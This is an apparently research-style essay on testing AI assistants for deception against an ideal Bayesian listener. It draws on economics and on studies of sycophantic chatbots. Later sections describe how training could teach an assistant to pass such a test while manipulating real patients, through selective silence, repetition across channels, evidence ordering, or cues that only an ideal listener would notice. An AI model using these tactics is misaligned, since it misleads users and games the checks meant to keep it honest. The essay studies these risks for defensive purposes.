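Suppose a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the seller can prove which it is. If buyers assume that a silent seller has an average product, worth 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by proving it. Once they do, silence means a 1, a 2 or a 3, which average 2, so sellers with a 3 prove their quality as well. Sellers with a 2 then do the same, until only sellers with a 1 stay silent and buyers treat silence as proof of the worst quality, a process economists call unravelling.

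Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument a year earlier. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. He could always disclose everything, so whatever he chooses to report must leave the buyer's estimate of the product at least as high as full disclosure would. But the buyer's estimates average back to the prior under either policy. If one set of estimates is never lower than the other and the averages are equal, the estimates must be equal in every case. The salesman therefore hides nothing that matters to the buyer. (In experiments, real buyers are often less suspicious than this.)

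Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can detect withholding. He points out that this is a strong assumption, since it means, in effect, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that unravelling stops when the listener is unsure what the speaker knows, because silence could then come from a speaker with nothing to tell.

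In the screening case, suppose an assistant reports negative results and stays silent about positive ones. An ideal listener who knows this policy, and knows that the result has arrived, infers from silence that the test was positive and assigns a credence of 9.2%. If the listener instead thinks there is only an even chance that the result has arrived, their credence after silence is just 1.7%. An assistant withholding a positive result has a credence of 9.2% and could have reported the result, so its silence is deceptive even relative to an ideal listener with a correct model of the policy.

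A speaker who can convey only some of the facts can also select which ones. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's facts. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst fact reported. The buyer understands how the seller picks facts but doesn't learn all of them. An ideal listener could absorb any number of facts, but the same problem arises if an assistant's answer has room for only a few.

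### Persuading a listener who knows the policy

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the outcome in full, and the judge knows which kind was chosen. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation and convict 30% of defendants if the investigation were perfectly accurate.

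The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones, or 30% + 70% × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants. Half of those incriminated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

This fits the averaging property, since the judge is at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the rest, which averages to the prior of 30%. The odds of guilt start at 3 to 7 and conviction needs odds of 1, so by Ville's inequality at most 3/7 of innocent defendants can ever be convicted, and the prosecutor reaches that limit exactly. If the judge required 99% confidence, the limit would be 0.43%. An ideal listener is therefore well protected against becoming nearly certain of a falsehood, but much less protected against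 being nudged over a modest threshold for action.

It is less clear that the prosecutor deceives anyone. After an incriminating result, the prosecutor and the judge both have 50% credence in guilt, so the report passes the deception test. The prosecutor influences the judge by choosing what evidence will exist, before there is any message to test. If the prosecutor already knew that a defendant was innocent and reported "incriminated" with the same frequencies, the judge would end up with the same beliefs, but the report would fail the test because the prosecutor's credence in guilt would be zero.

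Sobel gives examples where the speaker knows more than the listener. In the simplest, there are two states, 0 and 1. The speaker always sends message B in state 1, but sometimes sends A and sometimes B in state 0. If the states are equally likely and the speaker sends A half the time in state 0, a rational listener who hears B correctly infers that the chance of state 1 is two-thirds. But when the state is 0, B is deceptive because A would have revealed the state for certain.

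Sobel also discusses a version with audits, based on work by Madarász. The sender earns a reward for a favourable report and pays a larger penalty if an audit shows the report to be false. In equilibrium the sender tells the truth in the good state and sometimes lies in the bad one. The receiver audits when auditing is cheap, and otherwise settles on an estimate between the two states, which is too high whenever the state is bad. The receiver is therefore deceived in particular cases, and knows that this will happen, but is not deceived "on average", in Sobel's phrase. Sobel notes that in cheap-talk games, where sending a message costs nothing, the receiver can avoid such deception only by ignoring the sender altogether, which leaves the receiver worse off overall.

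### Sycophantic chatbots and ideal users

All these results assume that the listener knows how the speaker behaves, but users of a new chatbot may not. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such users to test whether sycophancy, a bias towards agreeing with the user, could explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas during long chatbot conversations.

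In the model, a user is trying to work out whether a claim is true, for example whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% confident of something asserts it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of data. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5. The chatbot doesn't know the truth itself.
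3. The chatbot tells the user about one of them.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two items at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply supports the opinion the user has just stated. Suppose the user has voiced doubts about the flu shot, and the day's two news items are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and that a child had a severe allergic reaction. A sycophantic chatbot that fabricates might mention the reaction or claim that the study did find a link. A factual one can only choose between true items, so it mentions the reaction. A given reply is sycophantic with probability π. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50% to 70% for the frontier models of the time.

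The user starts out 50% confident of the falsehood, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues varied π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each value. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. A naive user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. An informed user knows how sycophantic replies work and has a uniform prior over π, so they must use the conversation to infer both whether the claim is true and how sycophantic the chatbot is.

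| User | Chatbot | Rate of catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | Rises with π to 50% at π = 1; significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 |
| Naive | Factual | Lower, but still rises with π; above baseline from π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Fabricating | Much lower; above baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, and declining from 0.6 |
| Informed | Factual | Lower than for naive users, but rises with π; above baseline from π = 0.2 |

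Each data point multiplies the naive user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood takes twelve more data points for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of that ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, which is within the 1-in-99 bound. With a fabricating chatbot at π = 1, the replies contain no information about the world, and which opinion the chatbot reinforces depends on chance.

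A chatbot that tells the user only true facts can still make the user almost certain of a falsehood. When the user is 50% confident in the falsehood, a chatbot that is always sycophantic gives facts that support it 40% of the time, no more than an impartial one would. But a user who becomes more confident in the falsehood asserts it more often, and the chatbot then looks for facts that support it. Above about 71% confidence, most of the facts the user hears support the falsehood, and the user tends to become surer of it. With the paper's parameters, the user has roughly a 15% chance of reaching 99% confidence if the conversation can go on indefinitely.

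To separate sycophancy from unreliability, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents data at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Naive users spiralled with this chatbot too, but at every value of π above zero they did so less often than with the sycophantic fabricator.

#### When the speaker model is wrong

The naive user updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but goes wrong because of a false belief about the chatbot. This user assigns zero probability to the chatbot being sycophantic, and no amount of agreement from the chatbot can raise that probability. Many people would hesitate to call such a listener ideal.

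Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result about a user who states a hypothesis drawn from their current beliefs. The chatbot generates an example as if that hypothesis were true, and the user updates on it as if it were an unbiased sample from the world. The user's belief in each hypothesis still equals their prior when averaged over the hypotheses they might state and the examples they might receive.

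This resembles the averaging property but gives listeners none of its protection. When listeners model the speaker correctly, their beliefs average out to the prior across true and false cases, but tend towards the truth in each case. Here the average stays at the prior whatever the truth is, because nothing said in the conversation depends on the truth. Individual users still grow more confident, and if the exchange continues long enough, half of those who began undecided between two hypotheses will be sure of the wrong one.

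Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 by talking to GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it and saw another sequence. When the sequences were random even numbers chosen without regard to the hypothesis, 29.5% found the rule. When the chatbot was told to confirm the hypothesis, 8.4% did, and when it had no special instructions, 5.9% did. The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one explicitly prompted to be sycophantic.

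The sequences chosen to confirm people's hypotheses all obeyed the rule, so selection alone could mislead. But there was little support for the prediction that people shown these sequences would discover the rule less often than people shown sequences chosen to contradict their hypotheses. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, and the difference was not significant. The experiment also cannot distinguish a wrong model of how the chatbot chose its examples from poor reasoning, because a participant could have missed the rule whether or not they suspected the chatbot of picking agreeable examples.

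#### What a correct speaker model leaves

The informed user does much better because they give disagreement more weight than agreement. If they know that a factual chatbot is always sycophantic, its agreement tells them only that it found at least one supporting fact out of two. This is weak evidence, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3 instead of 1.5. If the chatbot disagrees, both facts must have gone against the user's view, so the odds move against it by a factor of 2.25. The sceptical buyer reasons the same way in assuming that the seller would have mentioned anything better.

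But the informed user in the simulations doesn't know π and has to learn it. This is easier when the chatbot fabricates often, because it then agrees suspiciously often, which explains why the rate of spirals declines at high π. A factual chatbot sometimes has to disagree because it has no supporting fact to offer. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this makes its sycophancy harder to detect, and informed users did spiral more often with it than with the fabricating chatbot.

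These results are consistent with the 1-in-99 bound, which applies to the informed user because that user has a correct model of how the chatbot works. The bound limits the user's rate of spirals to about 1% on average over the user's prior, which covers all values of π from 0 to 1. The rate can be higher at a single value if it is lower elsewhere. For instance, a rate of 2% could hold over at most half the range. The bound would be guaranteed at each value of π only for a user who knew π exactly.

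A wrong speaker model can produce false certainty in up to half of all conversations, while uncertainty about a correctly understood range of speakers produces it in at most about one in a hundred, on average. That average may not hold for the users of a particular chatbot, because the company releases it with one level of sycophancy, not a level drawn afresh from its users' priors. Even a small excess can affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the point that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

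Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users as an upper limit on how robust we can expect people to be, but some people would be more robust than the naive user. Someone who ignored the chatbot would never spiral, and someone who under-reacted to evidence, with c at 0.5, would need 23 more data points for the falsehood than against it, rather than 12. Both errors would protect people from a sycophantic chatbot, though they would also make people learn less from an honest one.

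### Choosing the ideal listener's speaker model

A definition of deception could give its ideal listener any of three models of the speaker, and the choice affects what an AI system may do.

If the listener assumes the speaker is impartial, as the naive user does, the definition counts both kinds of sycophancy as deception, though not always on the basis of a single message. If the factual chatbot's first two data point in opposite directions, its own credence is 50%, and mentioning either one moves the user 10 percentage points away from that. Neither message is worse than the other, so both pass the deception test. The test can detect the bias by the second round. If the user is now 60% confident of the falsehood and the new data are again split, the agreeable fact takes the user to 69%, while the other would have brought them back to 50%. The drawback of this speaker model is that exaggerations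 everybody sees through also count as deception.

If the listener instead knows the system's exact policy, predictable bias does no harm. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender who incurs one penalty for departing from the literal meaning of words and another for leaving the receiver with a belief that differs from the sender's own. The second penalty is based on the same comparison as the deception test. Raising it makes reports more informative but also more inflated, because the receiver discounts the inflation, as a rational reader of reference letters does. An assistant trained against such a listener could learn to exaggerate everything by a fixed amount. This would mislead people who didn't know the amount, and those who had come to expect exaggeration would be misled by a system that used words literally.

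Under this speaker model, a listener who knows that a chatbot always agrees learns nothing from its agreement and stays at 50%. The chatbot never disagrees, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how the listener would respond if it did. If they would ignore disagreement too, no message can change their belief, so by Sobel's definition the chatbot can't deceive them, however many facts it invents.

The third possibility is a listener like the informed user, who knows what kinds of speakers there are and has to infer which kind this one is. This seems the best of the three for testing AI systems, because it allows for reasonable suspicion without assuming that users have read the system's policy. The definition must then include a prior over policies as well as over the claim, and specify what the listener knows about the speaker's information, since that determines what the listener can infer from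 silence. A uniform prior over π is convenient for a simulation, but a developer who wanted a realistic one would have to find out what users know about chatbots. The ideal standard therefore needs facts about the audience, even though its updating rule doesn't depend on psychology.

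## Influence on real people that an ideal-listener test passes as honest

If a developer chooses an ideal listener who knows how the assistant decides what to say, any message that leaves this listener at the assistant's credence q passes the deception test, whatever its effect on an actual patient. Actual patients tend to infer too little from silence and to count the same evidence more than once, and their conclusions can depend on how the assistant splits and orders the evidence. The ideal listener has none of these weaknesses, so the assistant can exploit them all and still pass.

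### Silence

The assistant that reports only negative results passes the test if the ideal listener knows both its policy and that the result has arrived, because that listener correctly infers from the silence that the result is positive. A patient who infers nothing from the silence stays at 1%, while one who assumes that the assistant would have mentioned a positive result lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.11%, which is about eighty times too low.

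Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied how people respond to silence in a simple game. A sender could reveal or withhold private information, and a receiver then acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. If receivers had been as suspicious as the unravelling argument assumes, senders would have gained nothing by withholding.

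The players also stated their beliefs about each other. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. In the example of the seller whose product has a quality from 1 to 5, suppose buyers value a silent seller's product at 2.5. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 then do best to stay silent. Their products are worth 1.5 on average, so buyers overvalue them by one point on average. More sellers benefit from staying silent when buyers are more trusting.

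Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Most patients probably don't get it either, because they seldom find out that an assistant left something out.

A developer could catch some of these omissions and still use the ideal standard. The patient who takes silence as good news may be reasoning correctly from a wrong model of the speaker, and an ideal listener with the same model would also be misled. But a better model of the speaker doesn't help when people know exactly where their information comes from and still misjudge it.

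### The same evidence through several channels

Suppose the patient's positive result arrives in a notification, then in a letter, and then in the assistant's summary. An ideal listener who knows there was only one test still puts the probability at 9.2% after all three messages. A patient who treats each message as a new test multiplies the odds by 10 three times, raising them from 1:99 to 1,000:99, and ends at 91%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

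In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for this neglect in an experiment where participants knew how every message was produced. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for accuracy. Four computers each generated an unbiased estimate. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining the first estimate with one of the others. Anyone in the second group could calculate the other three estimates from these, so both groups had the same information.

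In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because the 12 is in all of them. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Enke and Zimmermann describe such answers with the formula

belief = s̄ + (3/8) × χ × (s₁ − s̄₋₁)

Here s̄ is the average of all four estimates, s₁ is the repeated one, and s̄₋₁ is the average of the other three. The number χ measures naivety. It is 0 for someone who fully corrects for the overlap and 1 for someone who averages the messages as they stand. Enke and Zimmermann report a median χ of 0.68 in the group with overlapping messages and 0.05 in the other group, with 47 people in each. Most people who saw overlapping messages, however, had a χ close to 0 or close to 1.

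The true number in that task was 10, so the people who double-counted the 12 happened to do better. Over many tasks this error averages out, because the repeated estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. It stops averaging out when a speaker chooses which estimate to repeat. If the first computer had produced the 0 instead of the 12, the messages would have been 0, 6, 4.5 and 5, and a fully naive listener would have answered 3.88. By choosing which of the four estimates to repeat, a speaker could therefore get that listener to answer as low as 3.88 or as high as 9.88, while an ideal listener would answer 7.75 every time.

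Enke and Zimmermann also tested people with real newspaper reports instead of abstract numbers. The reports covered two economic forecasts, one by a German research institute and one by a group to which the same institute had contributed. The participants' answers again suggested double counting. But the size of the error varied considerably between versions of the main experiment. In a group of 46 who could start whenever they felt ready, the median χ was only 0.24.

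Correlation neglect gives a speaker more power than simple repetition suggests. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) model a listener who knows how reliable each signal is by itself but assumes that the signals are independent. They prove that a sender with enough signals can lead this listener to almost any belief, whatever the true state of the world.

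Their example has two equally likely states and a malicious sender who wants the listener to be at least two-thirds confident of the wrong one. With a single signal, the sender can manage this a third of the time. With three signals, each right two times in three, the sender can arrange them as follows:

- Half the time, all three signals point to the truth.
- Half the time, one points to the truth and two point to the falsehood.

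Each signal is still right two-thirds of the time, as the listener believes. In the second case, the listener cancels two opposing signals, is left with one signal for the falsehood, and so becomes two-thirds confident of it. The sender therefore succeeds half the time. Levy and colleagues show that the success rate can reach two-thirds with ten signals that are each right 60% of the time, and that it approaches 100% as the number of signals grows.

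An ideal listener who knows the arrangement learns the truth every time, because a split of two to one occurs only when the majority is wrong. If the sender knows the truth, these messages get a perfect score on the deception test relative to the ideal listener. Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case because the sender can use any number of signals and the listener suspects nothing. Some of Enke and Zimmermann's participants could be fooled this way, while the rest mostly could not.

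### Splitting and ordering

A speaker who can't repeat evidence through several channels can still choose when to release it. To study this, economists needed a version of the prosecutor and judge in which the judge makes mistakes. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, supplied one by treating the listener's belief as a distorted copy of the ideal belief:

listener's belief = D(prior, ideal posterior)

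The function D can describe many kinds of error, including the weighted Bayes rule. The sender still chooses an investigation, and the beliefs an ideal listener could hold after seeing its result still average to the prior. But the sender's payoff now depends on how D changes each of those beliefs.

A listener's errors can make persuasion harder or easier. De Clippel and Zhang point out that the worst audience for a persuader is a listener who never updates, and the best is one who accepts any suggestion. They also prove that if the sender and listener can have any goals, Bayesian updating is neither always better nor always worse for the sender than other rules in a large class.

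*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) gives the example of a cautious judge who starts out 25% confident of guilt and convicts at 50%. After each piece of evidence, the judge moves only halfway from the current belief to the belief that Bayes' rule would give. To bring this judge to 50%, the prosecutor needs evidence that would bring an ideal judge to 75%. With only one investigation, the prosecutor can convict at most a third of defendants, compared with half before an ideal judge with the same prior, so the judge's error protects defendants in this case.

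The protection weakens when the prosecutor can order several rounds of tests. When the investigation clears a defendant completely, an ideal judge rules out guilt, and no later test can change that. The cautious judge's estimate of the probability of guilt only falls to 12.5%. The prosecutor can therefore keep ordering tests that are almost always accurate, and occasionally enough false positives will accumulate to secure a conviction. Azrieli and Das show that the overall conviction rate can exceed one-third this way, but never 62.5%.

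This kind of influence doesn't require false results either. Another of their examples can be adapted to a clinic that is paid for treatment. A patient is 50% confident of having a disease, and a scan settles the question. Like the cautious judge, the patient moves only halfway toward certainty with each message. If the scan is clear, the clinic reports it once, and the patient's confidence falls to 25%. If the scan shows disease, the clinic sends two separate messages, each conclusive on its own, which raise the patient's confidence to 75% and then 87.5%. The patient's average confidence is then about 56%, although only half of such patients are ill and every message is true.

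An ideal listener is certain after the first message in both cases, so both pass the ideal-listener test. For the cautious patient, stopping after one all-clear is deceptive, because a second would have lowered the patient's estimated chance of disease to 12.5%. Reporting the disease twice to this patient is not a fault. Azrieli and Das show that even a sender who shares the listener's goals exactly may need to repeat strong evidence before a cautious listener will act on it. A rule against repetition would therefore protect patients who double-count but harm those who under-react.

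For an ideal listener, the schedule makes no difference. A sender could replace any sequence of messages with a single one that produces the same beliefs equally often. Kobayashi proves that, under certain regularity conditions, timing is irrelevant to the sender in every persuasion problem exactly when the listener's rule is "divisible", which means that handling two pieces of evidence together or one after the other gives the same belief. The weighted Bayes rule is divisible only if d = 1. After two messages with likelihood ratios L₁ and L₂, it gives

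posterior odds = L₂^c × L₁^(cd) × (prior odds)^(d²)

When d is below 1, the later message counts for more than the earlier one. Changing c alters the strength of both messages equally, so it gives the speaker no reason to care about order.

It is less certain how well people fit these models. Azrieli and Das cite an experiment by Hoffman, Kagel and Levin (2011) in which people's final beliefs often depended on the order of the evidence. But the model also assumes that a person's latest belief captures everything that affects their next one, and they cite a 2025 experiment by Sarnoff in which this was not true of many people. If people instead weighed all the evidence correctly and made their error once, at the end, the speaker would gain nothing from sequencing the evidence.

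### What training would favour

A human speaker might never think of these schemes. The worry with AI systems is that training could find them without anybody intending it. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for how confident patients become that they need treatment, and subtracts a penalty when a message misleads an ideal listener:

score(m) = f_human(m) − λ × |f_ideal(m) − q|

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. The table below compares four options for a patient with a positive test who counts every message as new evidence. The last row assumes that both listeners mostly believe the lie.

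| What the assistant sends | Ideal listener | Patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message n ("about 9 have the disease") | about 9% | about 9% | 0.09 |
| The positive result, once | 9.2% | 9.2% | 0.09 |
| The positive result, through three channels | 9.2% | 91% | 0.91 |
| "You have the disease" | 95% | 95% | 0.95 − 0.86λ |

The lie scores best when there is no penalty. Repetition scores best once λ exceeds about 0.05, and raising λ further changes nothing because repetition is never penalized. The penalty removes the messages that would mislead an ideal listener, and the reward then favors whichever remaining message influences the patient most. The assistant can learn this without a theory of psychology, as long as it tries some messages that exploit an error during training and those messages are reinforced when they score well. The senders studied by Jin and colleagues arrived at a similar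 strategy by correctly guessing how receivers would respond to silence.

The argument depends on what the assistant is rewarded for. An assistant rewarded for the accuracy of patients' beliefs would have no reason to repeat the result three times to this patient. The argument also assumes that exploiting people's errors works better than the alternatives, which isn't always true. When the facts strongly favour a claim, laying them out clearly persuades both ideal and human listeners. If a system persuaded people mainly in this way, the ideal-listener test would miss little.

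A listener's errors can force a speaker to be more informative. Senkov and Kerman (2024), in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, describe a consultant who cares only whether a project is sustainable and a company that cares only whether it is profitable. Profitable projects are more often sustainable than unprofitable ones, but the company treats the two qualities as unrelated. It therefore won't follow a recommendation to continue a project unless the consultant makes that recommendation a more reliable sign of profit. The company makes the right choice 64.3% of the time, compared with 60% if it had understood the connection, while the consultant's success rate falls from 95% to 90.7%. With other starting probabilities, the same error can leave the company worse off.

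The laboratory experiments on silence and repetition show that people make these errors, but the senders were people or simple programs, not language models. Batista and Griffiths's number-rule experiment did use a language model. Although the model wasn't instructed to persuade people, it left them more confident but less likely to find the rule than random examples did. The experiment couldn't show whether the model did this by exploiting an error in people's reasoning. It also didn't reward the model for changing anyone's mind, so it doesn't test the optimization argument directly.

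### Cues that only an ideal listener would notice

An ideal-listener test can also classify a message as deceptive when it affects nobody. Suppose clinic rules forbid the assistant to give results in writing, so it tells patients only that a result has arrived. By an accident of training, it ends that sentence with an exclamation mark for 80% of negative results and 20% of positive ones. The patient has tested positive, and the message ends with an exclamation mark.

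An ideal listener who knows the assistant's policy takes the exclamation mark as a sign of a negative result and lowers their estimate of the probability of disease from 1% to 0.35%. The same sentence with a full stop would have raised the estimate to 2.9%, which is closer to the assistant's credence of 9.2%. The exclamation mark is therefore deceptive relative to the ideal listener. Real patients ignore the punctuation and stay at 1% either way, so a developer who trained the assistant to stop using the exclamation mark would not protect any of them.

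A cue like this is more worrying when it makes a message pass the ideal-listener test. If the assistant used an exclamation mark for every negative result and never for a positive one, an ideal listener would learn the result from the punctuation and move to exactly 9.2%. The assistant would pass as fully honest while telling patients nothing. The three signals in Levy and colleagues' example are likewise arranged so that the truth lies in a pattern the actual listener doesn't know to look for. An assistant under pressure to pass the test without alarming patients could succeed by putting bad news where only an ideal listener would find it.

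### Whether the fault lies with the listener

Someone who favours the ideal standard can reply that the patient at 91% has made a mistake. The assistant reported one result three times, never claimed there had been three tests, and left the patient free to ask. Blaming the assistant for the patient's mistake seems unfair and would treat patients as people who can't think for themselves.

The reply is most convincing if people could avoid the error by taking reasonable care. Enke and Zimmermann have some evidence on this. Before starting, their participants had to calculate the overlapping messages from example figures, which showed that they understood where the numbers came from. They then had five minutes for each task. Many still made the error, although they had a financial reason to avoid it. In the original version, people who saw the overlapping messages earned about €2.70 less than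 the others, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. When the experimenters tripled the payments, people spent longer on the tasks but were just as naive, with a median χ of 0.65.

How the information was presented mattered much more than the money. With only two computers and one intermediary, the error disappeared. Adding messages to the two-computer version, without making the necessary arithmetic harder, raised average naivety by 0.34. In the four-computer version, average naivety fell by 0.25 when people alternated between overlapping and independent messages and so had to notice the difference. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did had a similar effect. So most participants could do the arithmetic, but many didn't realize they needed to.

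This weakens the reply considerably, because the speaker usually decides how many messages to send and whether to mention that they share a source. If an assistant can prevent the error by adding "this is the same result you received on Monday", it is hard to blame the patient entirely for not working that out. Experience won't necessarily correct the error either. Enke and Zimmermann ran market experiments in which traders saw the true value after every round, and those who ignored the overlap showed little sign of learning. People with lower school grades and reasoning-test scores were also more likely to make the error, so an assistant that passed only the ideal-listener test could mislead the least able patients most.

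The reply is partly right. Many participants did correct for the overlap, and a speaker who doesn't know that a listener will double-count deserves little blame. But the deception test doesn't measure blame, since it has no intent requirement. Nor does a speaker fail the test every time a listener makes a mistake. If the patient would have reached 91% whatever the assistant said, repeating the result would pass.

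## A test built on a fitted model of human updating

The deception test can detect selective silence and repetition only if its listener equation predicts what people will actually conclude. The weighted Bayes rule is the obvious candidate because researchers have been collecting data relevant to its two exponents since the 1960s.

### How experimenters estimate c and d

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with urns. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) quotes an example by the psychologist Ward Edwards. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Most people put the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%.

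The urns are equally likely at the start, so the prior odds are 1. Since 1 to any power is 1, d has no effect, and c accounts for the whole error. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the twelve chips have a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. Someone who answers 70% has posterior odds of only 7/3, which means c = 0.25.

To measure d, an experimenter can vary the prior and hold the evidence fixed. Kahneman and Tversky did this in 1973 with short descriptions of men who were either engineers or lawyers. They told one group that 70 of the 100 men were engineers and another group that 30 were. Nobody knows what likelihood ratio people read into a description, but it cancels out when one group's odds are divided by the other's. By Bayes' rule, the resulting ratio should be about 5.4. On average, the groups put the probability that a man was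 an engineer at 55% and 50%, which gives a ratio of 1.2 and implies that d was only about 0.12.

Later studies mostly found milder base-rate neglect. Benjamin's review (also published as a 2019 handbook chapter) pools the urn experiments. The table applies the pooled estimates to message m ("right about nine times in ten"). A patient who hears m should arrive at a probability of 9.2%. The single-signal rows use the d from the one-shot experiments because the review gives no separate figure.

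| Type of experiment | c | d | Patient's belief after m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot samples | 0.20 | 0.60 | 9.1% |
| One-shot samples, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 | 25% |
| Single signal | 0.70 | 0.60 | 24% |
| Single signal, paid for accuracy | 0.86 | 0.43 | 50% |
| Signals arriving in sequence | 0.53 | 0.88 | 5.6% |

In all these estimates, people give too little weight to both the evidence and the prior, but whether m is deceptive depends on which estimate is used. With the one-shot figures, the patient's under-reaction to the test and neglect of the base rate happen to cancel, so m passes. With the single-signal figures, m alarms the patient, and with the sequential figures, it reassures the patient too much.

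The condition for an exact cancellation follows from setting the patient's odds equal to the assistant's:

10^c × (1/99)^d = 10/99

Taking logarithms shows that message m is accurate when 1 − d ≈ 0.5 × (1 − c). Message n ("about 9 have the disease") would have left the patient almost exactly at q, so suppose m fails whenever it leaves them more than five percentage points from q. Then m passes when d is between about 0.89 and 1.18 if c = 1, and between about 0.74 and 1.03 if c = 0.7.

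A screening result is one piece of evidence, so the single-signal estimates seem the most relevant. But Benjamin also finds that c tends to fall as each signal becomes more diagnostic, and a likelihood ratio of 10 is fairly strong. He uses c and d only to describe how answers depart from Bayes' rule, not as fixed traits.

#### Why d varies

The value of d depends partly on how a speaker presents the base rate. In the cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a cab in an accident was green. The correct probability that it was green is 41%, but the most common answer in one study was 80%, which ignores the base rate. Tversky and Kahneman found much less neglect of the base rate when they instead told people that 85% of the accidents involved blue cabs. Benjamin reports the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel's explanation that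 people use base rates more when those rates seem relevant to the case.

Confidence in the prior also matters. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* reports an experiment in which participants learned the prior from a grid of 100 black and white squares, which they saw for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. They then saw the result of a test that was 60% or 80% reliable. After the longer look, they gave more weight to the prior and less to the test. Uncertainty about the prior shouldn't affect an ideal listener's average answer, as long as the average prior is the same. Everyone did the quick version first, so practice may explain some of the difference. If the finding holds for patients, an assistant could raise d by making sure they are confident of the 1% figure before they hear their test result.

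The sequential experiments measure something slightly different, because the prior at each step is the person's own previous belief rather than a statistic they were given. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) fitted the weighted rule separately to each of 151 people who watched beads being drawn from a box. About 93% had a d above roughly 0.75. A patient with c = 1 and d = 0.75 would hold a belief of 24% after m, so even this fairly mild neglect would make the message fail.

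People also differ in c. In the individual estimates in *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), over-reaction to evidence is the most common pattern, followed by base-rate neglect, whereas Benjamin found mostly under-reaction. The rule may also be incomplete. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, proposes another weight for how common the evidence is, but the main prediction is still untested.

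### Models that take the wording into account

The weighted rule has no place for tone, repetition or the reason someone might have for speaking. The Bounded Pragmatic Listener, which Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, presents as work in progress, tries to include them. It starts from a theory in which listeners ask why a speaker chose these words, while speakers anticipate how listeners will take them. It then limits the listener's reasoning in three ways:

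- **Depth.** The listener may accept a statement at face value (k = 0), ask why someone would say it (k = 1), or also consider what the speaker wants people to believe about others' opinions (k = 2).
- **Prior compression.** The listener keeps only a rough version of the prior. A parameter β controls how rough it is.
- **Memory.** The listener compares the statement with N remembered examples, in which vivid, recent and frequently repeated ones are over-represented.

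When all three limits are removed, the model reduces to the standard theory.

Prior compression is another form of base-rate neglect, but it averages the prior with 50% instead of putting an exponent on it. At β = 1, and with a fully trusted source, the prior and 50% have equal weight, so a prior of 1% becomes 25.5%. A likelihood ratio of 10 then takes the patient to about 77%, compared with 50% for the listener with d = 0.5. The formula also moves the prior closer to 50% when the source is less credible. This is odd for rare diseases, because a patient who completely distrusted the assistant would start at 50% instead of 1%.

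Madhyastha tested the model on 5,000 statements from each of two collections of fact-checked claims, LIAR and MultiFC. A classifier based on nine simulated readers ranked a random true claim above a random false one 93% of the time on LIAR and 84% of the time on MultiFC. Simple features of the text and its source did slightly better on MultiFC, at 88%.

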